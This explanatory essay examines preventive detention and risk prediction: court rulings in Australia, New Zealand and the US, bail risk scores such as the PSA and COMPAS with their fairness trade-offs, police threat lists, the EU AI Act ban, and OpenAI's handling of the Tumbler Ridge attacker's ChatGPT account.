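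The High Court then extended the reasoning in *Fardon* to terrorism. Abdul Nacer Benbrika, a Melbourne cleric, had served 15 years for leading a terrorist group. A federal law allowed a court to keep him in prison for up to three more years at a time if he posed an unacceptable risk of committing a serious terrorism offence and nothing milder would work. In *Minister for Home Affairs v. Benbrika* (2021), five of the seven judges upheld the law. The main opinion compared this detention to confining people with infectious diseases or dangerous mental illnesses. Justice Stephen Gageler objected in dissent that the law also covered offences such as belonging to a terrorist group, which may be only remotely connected to violence.

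A year later the Court went further. In *Garlett v. Western Australia* (2022) it upheld, again by five votes to two, a state law that counted robbery among the crimes serious enough for detention after a sentence. Peter Garlett had pretended to have a gun and stolen a necklace and $20. Eighteen years earlier, the Court had upheld such detention in the case of a serial rapist. Judges still had to find an unacceptable risk in each case, so Garlett might still win on the facts, but the constitution now did little to limit the kinds of predicted harm for which a state could detain someone.

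### VERA-2R and the report nobody saw

The terrorism law depends on experts, who in Benbrika's case used VERA-2R, a guide to assessing violent extremists. It lists 34 main indicators, covering a person's beliefs, social contacts, history and capacity for violence, commitment, and signs that he may be moving away from extremism. The assessor rates each one low, moderate or high, then reaches an overall judgment. The assessor doesn't add up points or look up how often similar people reoffended, as assessors do with Static-99R, the score sheet for sex offenders. Too few terrorists have been released to build a table of reoffending rates, and few of those released have attacked again.

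The Department of Home Affairs had commissioned a study of such tools from Emily Corner, a criminologist at the Australian National University. In 2020 she and a colleague reported that VERA-2R lacked a sound theoretical and empirical basis, and they doubted that it could predict what it was supposed to. Later that year the government asked a court to detain Benbrika, relying on experts who had used the tool. The government did not give the report to his lawyers, who learned of it only after the court had ordered his detention.

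The failure to disclose the report was worse than the use of psychiatric evidence in *Barefoot*, where the defence at least knew about the research and could put it to the jury. Justice Elizabeth Hollingworth of the Supreme Court of Victoria later strongly criticised this failure. Without the report, the judge who detained Benbrika could not weigh the tool properly. The report does not prove that Benbrika was harmless, since an expert can have good reasons for concern without a good tool.

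Grant Donaldson, who reviewed counterterrorism laws as Australia's Independent National Security Legislation Monitor, recommended in a report published in 2023 that Parliament repeal continuing detention and rely on supervision in the community. The government kept the power, but when Benbrika's detention order expired that December, it asked for three years of supervision instead of more detention, and Hollingworth granted one year.

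### When a minister gives the order

The High Court has been much stricter where no judge makes the decision. *NZYQ v. Minister for Immigration* (2023) concerned a stateless Rohingya man who had served a sentence for a sexual offence against a child. Australia wanted to deport him, but no country would take him, so he faced indefinite detention. The Court ruled unanimously that such detention is lawful only if it can reasonably be seen as necessary for a legitimate purpose other than punishment. Deportation could not be that purpose when there was no real prospect of deporting him. The government had to release about 150 people within weeks. The judges added that a preventive detention law might still apply to someone who posed an unacceptable risk.

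Ministers then put ankle tags on many of those released and ordered them to stay at home from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. In *YBFZ v. Minister for Immigration* (2024), the High Court struck down these rules by five votes to two. It treated both measures as punitive on their face and found that a broad wish to protect the community did not justify letting a minister impose them. The next day, the government issued replacement rules that set a higher threshold of risk.

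A British court would very likely have accepted an eight-hour curfew, since the House of Lords had accepted curfews of up to 14 hours for control orders. The Australian High Court had accepted a night curfew in *Thomas v. Mowbray*, but that curfew was imposed by a court. So in Australia a judge may keep a man in prison after his sentence for robbery ends, while a minister had no valid power to keep another man at home at night. Requiring a court to make the order is a sensible limit on governments, but it helps the person detained less, because a hearing does not necessarily make the prediction of dangerousness more accurate.

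### New Zealand's two-stage test

New Zealand uses extended supervision orders, which can impose electronic tags, curfews and near-constant monitoring for up to ten years at a time, and public protection orders, which confine people in a secure residence on prison grounds. Parliament classed public protection orders as civil. Mark Chisnall, who had committed serious sexual offences when young, argued that both kinds of order breached his right not to be punished twice.

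The Court of Appeal agreed in 2021, and the Supreme Court upheld the core of its ruling in December 2024. New Zealand judges first ask whether an order is in substance a second punishment, looking at its link to the earlier crime and its effect on the person. If it is, they then ask whether the government has shown that the order can be justified in a free and democratic society, which the government had not done in *Chisnall*.

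New Zealand judges cannot strike down a statute, so when Chisnall won, they declared the law inconsistent with the Bill of Rights Act, and the government then had to respond to Parliament. The Law Commission, which advises on reform, has proposed a single new statute with more emphasis on treatment and on the mildest measure that will work. Meanwhile, courts have continued to make orders under the old laws.

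### Comparing the tests

The courts have drawn on five tests, usually in combination.

| Test | What the judge asks | Where it carried most weight |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Does the law call the measure preventive or civil? | The German ruling of 2004 |
| Purpose | Does the state mean to protect people? | *Fardon*, *Benbrika*, *Garlett* |
| Conditions | Does daily life differ from prison? | *M.*, the UN committee on Fardon |
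| Treatment | Can the detainee work towards release? | *James, Wells and Lee*, *Ilnseher* |
| Necessity | Does the aim really require this restraint? | *NZYQ*, *YBFZ*, *Chisnall* |

The label is the weakest test because the legislature that wants the power also writes the label. A test of purpose is not much better because a state can always cite public safety, as it can under the test in *Bell*. A test of conditions is harder to meet through wording alone. It led Germany to build new centres and hire therapists, whereas *Seling* ruled out that kind of challenge in the United States. A treatment requirement gives detainees a route to release, but it does little for a man who would never have reoffended, since he has nothing to treat.

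Asking whether a restraint is necessary comes closest to testing the prediction of dangerousness, because restraining a harmless person protects nobody. New Zealand's approach also has an advantage over the American and European ones. If the legality of detention depends on whether it counts as punishment, judges who think some detention is unavoidable have a reason to deny that it is punishment. New Zealand judges can admit that it is punishment and then require the government to justify it. Justifying it properly would require evidence of how often such predictions come true. In Benbrika's case, the government already had evidence on this, but his lawyers did not see it.

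## Risk scores in bail decisions since 2011

American bail courts have far more data than the experts in Benbrika's case, who had very few released terrorists to learn from. The courts handle very large numbers of defendants, release most of them, and usually learn within months who missed a hearing or was arrested again. Researchers have used these records to build risk assessment instruments of the same general kind as Static-99R. They have also tested one such instrument in randomised trials, which would be hard to do with sex offenders or terrorism suspects.

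### How the PSA scores a defendant

Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score in 2011, and in 2013 it adopted the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, had funded the PSA's development, which used about 750,000 cases from 300 jurisdictions (*Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico*). The PSA uses the defendant's age and eight facts about the current charge and criminal history, but not race or sex. Staff take this information from official records and may not use anything the defendant tells them.

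The PSA gives two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest of any kind, and a yes-or-no flag for a new arrest for violence. The points come from *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a guide by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the organisation that supports courts using the tool.

| Factor | Missed court | New arrest | Violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | | 2 | |
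| Current charge is violent | | | 2 |
| Current charge is violent and aged 20 or younger | | | 1 |
| Another charge already pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Any earlier conviction | 1 | | 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | | 1 | |
| Earlier felony conviction | | 1 | |
| Earlier violent convictions | | 1 (2 if three or more) | 1 (2 if three or more) |
| Missed court in the past two years | 2 (4 if twice or more) | 1 (2 if twice or more) | |
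| Missed court before that | 1 | | |
| Earlier sentence of 14 days or more in custody | | 2 | |

Police arrest a hypothetical 21-year-old man for punching someone outside a bar. He is already awaiting trial for shoplifting. He has one earlier conviction, for a non-violent misdemeanour, for which he got 20 days in jail, and he missed a hearing eight months ago.

For missed court, he gets one point for the pending charge, one for the conviction and two for the missed hearing. The four points convert to a score of 4. For a new arrest, he gets two points for his age, three for the pending charge, one for the misdemeanour, one for the missed hearing and two for the jail sentence. The nine points convert to a score of 6, the highest possible. For violence, he gets two points for the current charge, one for the pending charge and one for the conviction. The total of four is the minimum for the flag.

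No court has found him guilty of shoplifting, but without that charge his new-arrest score would fall to 4 and the violence flag would disappear. A pending charge can add more points to the new-arrest score than any other single factor. Counting an unproven charge this way is hard to accept on Justice Stevens's broad reading of the presumption of innocence, but unobjectionable on the narrow reading, because the score is not evidence at his trial.

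Some of the other inputs are also less reliable than they appear. Under the *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022), a missed hearing generally counts even if the defendant says he was in hospital, or if nobody can confirm that he received the summons. Missing one hearing for two cases counts as two failures. A sentence of "time served" counts as a jail sentence if it was at least 14 days. A man who spends three weeks in jail because he cannot pay bail, and then pleads guilty to a misdemeanour so that he can go home, will therefore start with three points towards a new-arrest score the next time police arrest him.

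The formula is the same everywhere, but each county or state writes its own policy for turning the scores into a recommendation. These policies were originally called Decision Making Frameworks, and the organisation's current guide, *How the PSA Works*, now calls them Release Conditions Matrices. Local officials decide how much risk is too much, a question the federal bail statute also leaves open, and the judge may reject the resulting recommendation. The officials must also decide how to interpret the new-arrest score, which covers any offence that carries possible jail time. A man can score 6 because he is likely to shoplift again, so the score alone is weak evidence of dangerousness in the legal sense.

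### An algorithm against New York's judges

The best-known evidence that a computer could outperform judges comes from New York City. For *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a machine-learning program on several hundred thousand cases from 2008 to 2013. New York law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so the main results concern missed hearings. In a simulation, jailing the defendants whom the program ranked as riskiest could cut missed hearings by up to 24.7% with no increase in the number of people jailed, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% with no increase in missed hearings.

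As with other forms of detention, nobody can observe what a jailed person would have done if released. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. The judge may have jailed him for a good reason that was not recorded in the file, such as hearing him threaten to flee.

Kleinberg and his colleagues partly got round the problem by using chance differences between strict and lenient judges, as the Philadelphia and Miami study did:

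1. The researchers took the people whom the most lenient judges had released. Their outcomes were on record.
2. They ranked these people by predicted risk and, on paper, jailed the riskiest until the release rate matched a stricter judge's.
3. They compared missed hearings among those still free with missed hearings among the people whom the stricter judge had actually released.

The program did better than the stricter judges, and this comparison didn't require guessing how jailed people would have behaved. The larger figures are less reliable because they assume that jailed defendants would have behaved much like released defendants with similar records.

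Judges had particular trouble with the riskiest defendants, releasing people with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as people with a 48% risk, according to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions. A second program, trained to imitate the judges' decisions instead of predicting defendants' behaviour, also did better than the judges, presumably because it learned what they generally paid attention to and left out their day-to-day inconsistency. The journal version, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), adds that every category of crime, including violent crime, fell in the simulations, and that courts could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

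No judge had used the program, however, and it was far more flexible than the PSA's short list of points. Simpler tools have a less certain advantage over people. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported that untrained volunteers predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result, but found that algorithms beat people in three other datasets. The gap was especially wide when the volunteers did not get immediate feedback on their predictions. Bail judges rarely get it either, so the experiments without it are closer to their situation.

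### What judges did with the scores

Kentucky's 2011 law made release without money bail the default for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, though judges could depart from it if they gave a reason. The law professor Megan Stevenson found that the share of defendants judges released without money bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, but more than half of that increase had disappeared by the start of 2016. Stevenson told The Intercept (2020) that "judges were going back to their prior ways."

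She also found in her 2018 article that the number of people who left jail before trial rose much less than expected from the change in bail terms. Missed hearings and new arrests rose too, and racial disparities in detention did not shrink. Kentucky had no control group, so other changes over those years may explain part of these results, but it is hard to attribute the return to old habits to anything except the judges.

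Judges might sensibly override a risk score if they know something that the tool leaves out. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang tested this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2025), using bail cases in which judges could override an algorithm. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better, and seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to react less to striking facts. A court would need good records to find out which judges' overrides improve decisions.

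Randomised trials better isolate the effect of showing judges a score. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers gave the judge a PSA report in about half of 1,891 bail hearings, chosen at random. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) tested whether the reports helped the judge tell who would miss court or be arrested again.

The random assignment solves much of the missing-outcome problem. Suppose each half has 1,000 defendants. Because the halves are alike, about the same unknown number in each would stay out of trouble if released. The judge releases 700 of these harmless people in the half without reports and 720 in the half with reports. Nobody knows how many harmless people had to post bail in either half, but there must be about 20 fewer in the half with reports. Researchers can directly count the opposite mistake, releasing someone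 who then gets into trouble.

Ben-Michael and his colleagues found that seeing the reports made the judge slightly more likely to agree with the PSA's recommendation but made no significant difference to the judge's accuracy. Following the recommendation automatically would have produced significantly more errors about missed hearings and violent arrests than the judge made, largely by requiring cash bail from people who would have caused no trouble. A large language model available in 2024 also did worse than the judge, though that is weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

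*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial of the PSA in four Utah counties. The data cover 9,855 cases, and the analysis uses only each person's first arrest in the study period. Judges made these first bail decisions online, without the contested hearing that *Salerno* relied on. They read the charges and an officer's sworn account, usually a paragraph or two long, and could look up the person's criminal history. A random half of the defendants also had a PSA report in the file.

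| Share of all cases | Dane, no report | Dane, report | Utah, no report | Utah, report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSA for release, judge released | 54.1% | 57.3% | 13.3% | 18.0% |
| PSA for release, judge set cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| PSA against release, judge released | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| PSA against release, judge set cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% | 29.0% | 30.3% |

"Release" here means release without having to pay. Some people who could have left without paying stayed in jail for other reasons, such as an immigration hold, and some people with cash bail paid it and went home.

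In Utah, the reports had a clear effect on judges' decisions. When the PSA's recommendation was release, judges set cash bail about 80% of the time if they had not seen the report and about 72% of the time if they had, so even those who saw it rejected most recommendations to release.

In the two trials, the PSA's recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions in Dane County and much milder than the judges' decisions in Utah. Both places used the same formula, so the difference must come from the local frameworks, the judges or the defendants. A trial of the PSA in one county is therefore partly a trial of that county's own policy, and its result may not apply to other counties.

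### Equal risk, different effects

Some Utah judges set bail without seeing a PSA report. Among their defendants whom the PSA would have released, police arrested 9.8% of those the judges released and 14.0% of those who had to post bail within two years. The judges may have spotted riskier people whom the PSA had missed. Alternatively, some defendants who had to post bail may have gone to jail because they could not pay, lost a job or a home, and been arrested afterwards as a result. A risk score cannot distinguish these explanations, because it estimates only what a person will do if released. Imai and his colleagues argue that a judge also needs to know what the same person would do if restrained.

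They sort defendants into four groups according to whether a new arrest would follow each possible decision. The last two columns below are an invented example with two sets of 100 defendants, all with the same risk score.

| Group | New arrest if released? | New arrest if restrained? | First hundred | Second hundred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No | 68 | 60 |
| Preventable | Yes | No | 22 | 5 |
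| Backlash | No | Yes | 2 | 10 |
| Hopeless | Yes | Yes | 8 | 25 |

If the judge releases everyone, 30 people in each hundred are arrested again (the preventable and the hopeless), so the two sets are equally risky. If the judge restrains everyone, 10 people in the first hundred are arrested again (the backlash group and the hopeless), compared with 35 in the second. The first set might be men caught up in a quarrel that will cool within weeks, and the second might be men whose jobs keep them out of trouble. All 200 people have the same risk score, but restraint reduces the number arrested by 20 in the first set and increases it by five in the second.

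Even in the first hundred, restraint changes nothing for 76 people, of whom 68 would not have offended anyway and eight would have offended regardless. The Philadelphia and Miami study found that detention raised arrests after the case ended, which is a reason to take seriously the backlash group, people who offend only if restrained.

A triage score, as Imai and his colleagues use the term, would estimate a person's chances of belonging to each group. They have not built one. A basic obstacle is that nobody can observe which group a person belongs to, because each person is either released or restrained, never both. Even perfect data on averages would leave the sizes of the groups uncertain. In the first hundred, for example, restraint prevents a net 20 arrests, which could reflect 22 preventable cases and two of backlash, or 20 preventable cases and no backlash.

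The researchers therefore evaluate whole systems for making decisions. They rate the harm of each outcome and of bail itself, and can add a penalty, which they call regret, for restraining someone who would have caused no trouble. They then estimate which system does best on average. They restrict how the ratings can combine so that they never need the exact size of each group. They also assume that, after allowing for everything in the file, nothing else connects a judge's decision with the defendant's later conduct. This is more believable in Utah than in most courts, because the researchers had the same papers as the judges and there was no hearing at which to pick up other clues. A judge might still have remembered a defendant from an earlier case.

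The more harmful the researchers assumed cash bail to be, the better decisions made with PSA reports looked compared with those made without them. A modest penalty for needless restraint generally made the reports look better still, but a larger one added little. No trial can settle how many needless restraints one prevented crime is worth. A county makes that choice when it adopts a cut-off score, whether or not anyone discusses it.

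### COMPAS and two kinds of fairness

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an analysis of COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. The tool's mistakes tended to overstate the risk for black defendants and understate it for white defendants. Among defendants with no new offence on record within two years, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had a medium-risk or high-risk score. Among those who reoffended, 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants had a low score.

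Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. Statisticians call such a score calibrated across groups. Among defendants with medium or high scores, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended.

Both sets of figures were correct. Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan soon proved that an imperfect tool generally cannot meet both sides' standards when the groups reoffend at different rates. In Broward County, about 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended within two years.

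Suppose, for example, that a tool flags 70% of the people in each group who would reoffend, and that its positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who would reoffend, is also 70% in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged among those who would | 350 (70%) | 140 (70%) |
| Would not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Flagged among those who would not | 150 (30%) | 60 (7.5%) |
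| Flags that are right | 350 of 500 (70%) | 140 of 200 (70%) |

A harmless person in group A is four times as likely to get a flag as a harmless person in group B. The general proof follows the same steps. Let p be the base rate, s the share of future offenders whom the tool flags, and v the share of flags that are right. For every person in the group there are ps correct flags, and so ps(1 − v)/v false ones. Dividing by the share of harmless people, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate:

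false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × s

If s and v are the same in both groups but p differs, the false positive rates must also differ, unless the tool is never wrong when it flags someone (v = 1) or catches nobody (s = 0). Adjusting the tool to equalize these rates creates another inequality. A court could lower group A's rate to match group B's by requiring a higher score before restraining people from group A, but it would then release some of them while jailing less risky people from group B.

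For preventive detention, ProPublica's measure seems closer to the injustice that worries most people, because it concerns people who would have harmed nobody. Northpointe's measure matters more to a judge deciding about a flagged defendant, who wants to know how often flagged defendants reoffend. The proof applies to judges as well as software, since a judge who sorts people into dangerous and safe also makes errors at some rate in each racial group.

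Sandra Mayson, who also co-wrote the Harris County study, argued in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) that the problem begins with the records on which any forecast is based. Suppose that 40% of people in each of two neighbourhoods commit some minor offence each year, and that police catch half of the offenders in the first neighbourhood and a quarter in the second. The arrest rates will be 20% and 10%. A tool trained on arrests will rate people from the first neighbourhood as twice as risky, and it will appear perfectly calibrated when checked against later arrests. Judges who read the same criminal records will make the same mistake, so getting rid of the algorithm would not help.

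Mayson's remedies include predicting only serious violence, for which arrests are probably a better guide to conduct, and responding to high risk with support where possible. Predicting only serious violence would rule out a scale like the PSA's new-arrest score and bring back the problem of low base rates, because few defendants commit serious violence before trial. Her argument also does not explain every difference between groups. If one group does offend more, perhaps because it is poorer, accurate data would still produce unequal error rates. Mayson accepts that any prediction carries past inequality forward.

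### A secret score at sentencing

Anyone can check how the PSA calculates its scores, but Northpointe treated the COMPAS calculation as a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) concerned a COMPAS score used at sentencing, which is meant to punish as well as prevent. Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. His COMPAS report rated him high risk on all three of its scales.

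The official report that included Loomis's COMPAS assessment warned that the scores were not meant to decide whether someone went to prison or for how long. The judge nevertheless told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He refused probation, citing the score, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision, and imposed six years in prison and five years of supervision.

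Loomis argued that due process entitled him to a sentence based on accurate information, and that he could not check the score's accuracy without knowing how COMPAS weighed the facts. The justices unanimously rejected his appeal. They pointed out that he had seen the same report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about matters such as his 12 earlier arrests. He could have corrected a wrong answer, or argued from other evidence that the score was too high.

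Checking the input data protects a defendant against a clerk's mistake but not against a bad formula. If COMPAS gave too much weight to arrests, Loomis could confirm that he had 12 of them but could not show that the weight was wrong. A defence expert testified that the court did not know whether the program was comparing Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. A terrorism suspect is in a somewhat similar position when he learns the facts alleged against him but not how an official used them to make a prediction.

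Loomis also objected that a score based on groups denied him an individual sentence, and that COMPAS took his sex into account. The justices allowed the use of sex because it made the predictions more accurate. They thought reliance on group data would raise a constitutional problem only if the score decided the outcome. Courts may therefore not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and it may not be the determining factor in whether he can live safely in the community. Reports containing COMPAS scores must also carry four warnings:

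- The company has kept the weighting of factors secret.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin.
- Some studies had raised the question whether it rates too many minority offenders as high risk.
- Users must keep monitoring and adjusting such tools as populations change.

The limits seem hard to enforce. The trial judge said afterwards that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and the justices accepted that other factors supported his decision. Any judge could say he would have imposed the same sentence, perhaps sincerely, without knowing how much a bar chart marked "high" affected him. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) notes that COMPAS's developer had said he did not design it for sentencing. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

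### Where courts use scores now

Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah have adopted the PSA statewide, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Implementing the PSA*. The page also lists more than a hundred counties and cities in other states, including Los Angeles County, Cook County (Chicago) and three counties that started in 2026. Other places use Virginia's or Ohio's instruments, COMPAS, or a tool of their own. An undated survey by Mapping Pretrial Injustice, a project critical of these tools, counted 11 entire states and 178 other counties using one of the common national instruments before trial.

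The organisation behind the PSA has tried to make it easier to challenge than COMPAS. Its *PSA Requirements* (2022) require courts to show all nine factors and all three results in every report, and forbid them to merge the results into one number. The evaluators who validated the PSA in New Mexico warn judges not to let it replace their judgement of the individual case. In the study by Angelova and her colleagues, that advice is sound for the small minority of judges whose overrides improved on the algorithm, but most judges would have done better to follow the recommendation.

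## Threat predictions by police and AI companies

A bail score goes to a judge, and the defendant can usually challenge it. Police forces and AI companies also predict who will be violent, but they do it outside court. The people they assess often face no charge and do not know they are being assessed.

### Chicago's list

In 2013 the Chicago Police Department tried out its Strategic Subject List, which named the 426 people it thought most likely to shoot someone or be shot. The first version relied on arrest records. Research had shown that people arrested alongside someone who later became a murder victim were unusually likely to be murdered themselves, so analysts looked for people with several such links. District commanders received the names but little guidance on what to do with them.

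Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood of RAND, a research institute, evaluated the pilot in *Predictions Put into Practice* (2016). They compared the city's homicide figures with the earlier trend, and people on the list with unlisted people who had similar records and social links. The list had no detectable effect on homicides in the city, or on a listed person's chance of being shot or killed. But people on the list were nearly three times as likely as the comparison group to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suspected that some officers had used the list to find suspects after shootings.

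In the year after the list came out, 405 people were murdered in Chicago, including three of the 426 people on the list. The murder rate on the list was dozens of times higher than the city's average, so the analysts had found people in real danger. But preventing all three murders would have reduced the city's total by less than 1%.

The department later scored almost everyone it had recently arrested, nearly 400,000 people. It said in 2016 that more than 70% of that year's shooting victims were on the list, though this is less impressive given how many people the list covered. Chicago's inspector general reported in January 2020 that the department had dropped the scores two months earlier, and criticised the scores for counting arrests that never led to a conviction.

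Being on the list could help cause the violence it predicted, if Robert McDaniel's account is right. In 2013 a police commander visited McDaniel, a 22-year-old with no record of violence, to warn him that officers were watching him. McDaniel told Matt Stroud of The Verge in 2021 that the police attention had led neighbours to take him for an informer, and that people had shot him twice as a result.

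### Britain's homicide project and the European ban

In April 2025 the civil liberties group Statewatch published documents about a British government study that officials had first called the "homicide prediction project". The Ministry of Justice was testing whether police and probation data could improve forecasts of which offenders would kill. The documents mentioned data on between 100,000 and 500,000 people. Statewatch said the data covered victims and people with no convictions, and included details such as self-harm. The ministry replied that it had used data only on people with at least one conviction, and that the project was purely research.

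Murder is so rare that even a very good tool would be wrong about most of the people it flagged. England and Wales record fewer than 600 homicides a year. Even if 600 people in a database of 500,000 would kill someone within a year, the hypothetical 90% accurate tool from the earlier examples would flag 540 of them and about 50,000 others, so roughly 1% of its flags would be correct.

The European Union has banned some predictions of this kind. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of its AI Act has forbidden selling, putting into service or using an AI system that assesses a person's risk of committing a crime "based solely on" profiling them or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate things about someone, such as their behaviour. The Act's preamble bases the ban on the presumption of innocence and says that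 people should be judged on their actual behaviour, which is close to the broad reading of the presumption. It gives nationality, number of children, debt and type of car as examples of characteristics that are not enough to base a prediction on.

The ban's one express exception allows police to use AI to support a human assessment of whether someone is involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. The ban also does not cover forecasts about places, or searches for suspicious transactions that do not profile individuals. The whole Act exempts systems used exclusively for national security, where many of the most serious predictions are made.

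The ban covers only predictions based "solely" on profiling. A tool that combines profiling with other relevant evidence can fall outside it, though the Act then generally treats the tool as high-risk and imposes duties such as human oversight. A list like Chicago's would be hard to defend if officers acted on the score alone, but a police force could add a human reviewer and some facts about past offences and argue that it no longer relied only on profiling. The ban is strongest against forecasts about people with no link to any crime.

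### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge attack

AI companies have a different kind of evidence, because some users tell chatbots what they are thinking of doing. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who later attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to a letter from OpenAI vice president O'Leary (2026) to Canada's AI minister, staff reviewed the account to decide whether it broke the company's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned it but "did not identify credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral.

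On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five children and an education assistant at the school, and then herself. The Government of British Columbia (2026) counts eight people killed and 27 wounded, not including her. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the attack, as the force confirmed in the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*. Once her name was public, the company found that she had opened a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. She had therefore been able to keep using ChatGPT after the ban without OpenAI knowing it was her.

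About a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the account and some wanted to call the police, but leaders decided against it in June, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Wall Street Journal. Lawsuits filed in September allege that the company's public relations chiefs overruled the safety team. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that its global affairs chief had been involved, and denied that political or public relations concerns had played any part, as Bond reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

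The reviewers may have applied the old threshold correctly, because the attack was eight months away and so not imminent in the ordinary sense. A rule based on how soon an attack will come can miss someone who is likely to carry one out eventually.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be about to commit violence without discussing "the target, means, and timing" in a chat. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. She said the company would have reported the June account under the new criteria. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) still gives the test as "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". If that covers an attack eight months away, OpenAI is using "imminent" much more loosely than usual. O'Leary also dated the work with experts to "several months ago", which suggests that it began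 before the attack. She did not say whether staff had rechecked accounts banned under the old criteria.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). That is about one referral for every five million users, based on Kwon's figure of more than a billion users in a statement quoted by MobileSyrup. The company said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, but it did not say how many had led to arrests or how the total compared with earlier quarters. It has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not committed to including those figures.

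### The lawsuits

The families of seven victims sued OpenAI in April, and thirty people who had been at the school sued on 2 September. British Columbia sued later that month in federal court in San Francisco. It accuses the company of negligence and of designing an unsafe product, according to TechSpot's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The province wants OpenAI to pay for the emergency response and the town's recovery, and it wants the court to order changes in how the company handles threats of violence. It says a call to the RCMP would have prevented the attack, which is difficult to prove because nobody knows what the police would have found or done.

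OpenAI had already filed dozens of motions to dismiss the victims' suits (Weichel (2026), *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Its lawyers argued that any case belonged in British Columbia (Proctor (2026), *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). On 7 December it argued more broadly that it does not have the "special duty to warn" of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. It added that ChatGPT had refused the attacker's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times (Bot Mutiny (2026), *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*). These figures help OpenAI answer the claim that ChatGPT assisted her, but they may hurt it on the question of warning, because each refusal was also a sign that something was wrong. Many of the refusals, however, may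 have come from the second account, which the company says it did not know about.

### The duty in *Tarasoff*

The psychotherapist's duty comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In the summer of 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman when she came back from Brazil. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have worked out that she was Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked campus police to detain Poddar so that doctors could commit him. Officers questioned him, thought he was rational, and let him go after he promised to stay away from her. The head of psychiatry then ordered staff to take no further steps to detain him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and Poddar killed her that October.

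Under the common law, people generally have no duty to control someone else's conduct or to warn those endangered by it. California's Supreme Court made an exception because of the special relationship between therapist and patient. A therapist who concludes, or by the standards of the profession should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps. Under the ruling, the therapists could owe damages for failing to warn Tarasoff, but they were immune from liability for failing to have Poddar confined.

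Justice Stanley Mosk agreed that these therapists could be liable because they had predicted the violence. He objected to holding therapists liable for violence they "should" have predicted, since psychiatrists had no reliable standard for predicting it. Justice William Clark, dissenting, thought the duty would discourage patients from speaking openly and push therapists to commit more harmless people.

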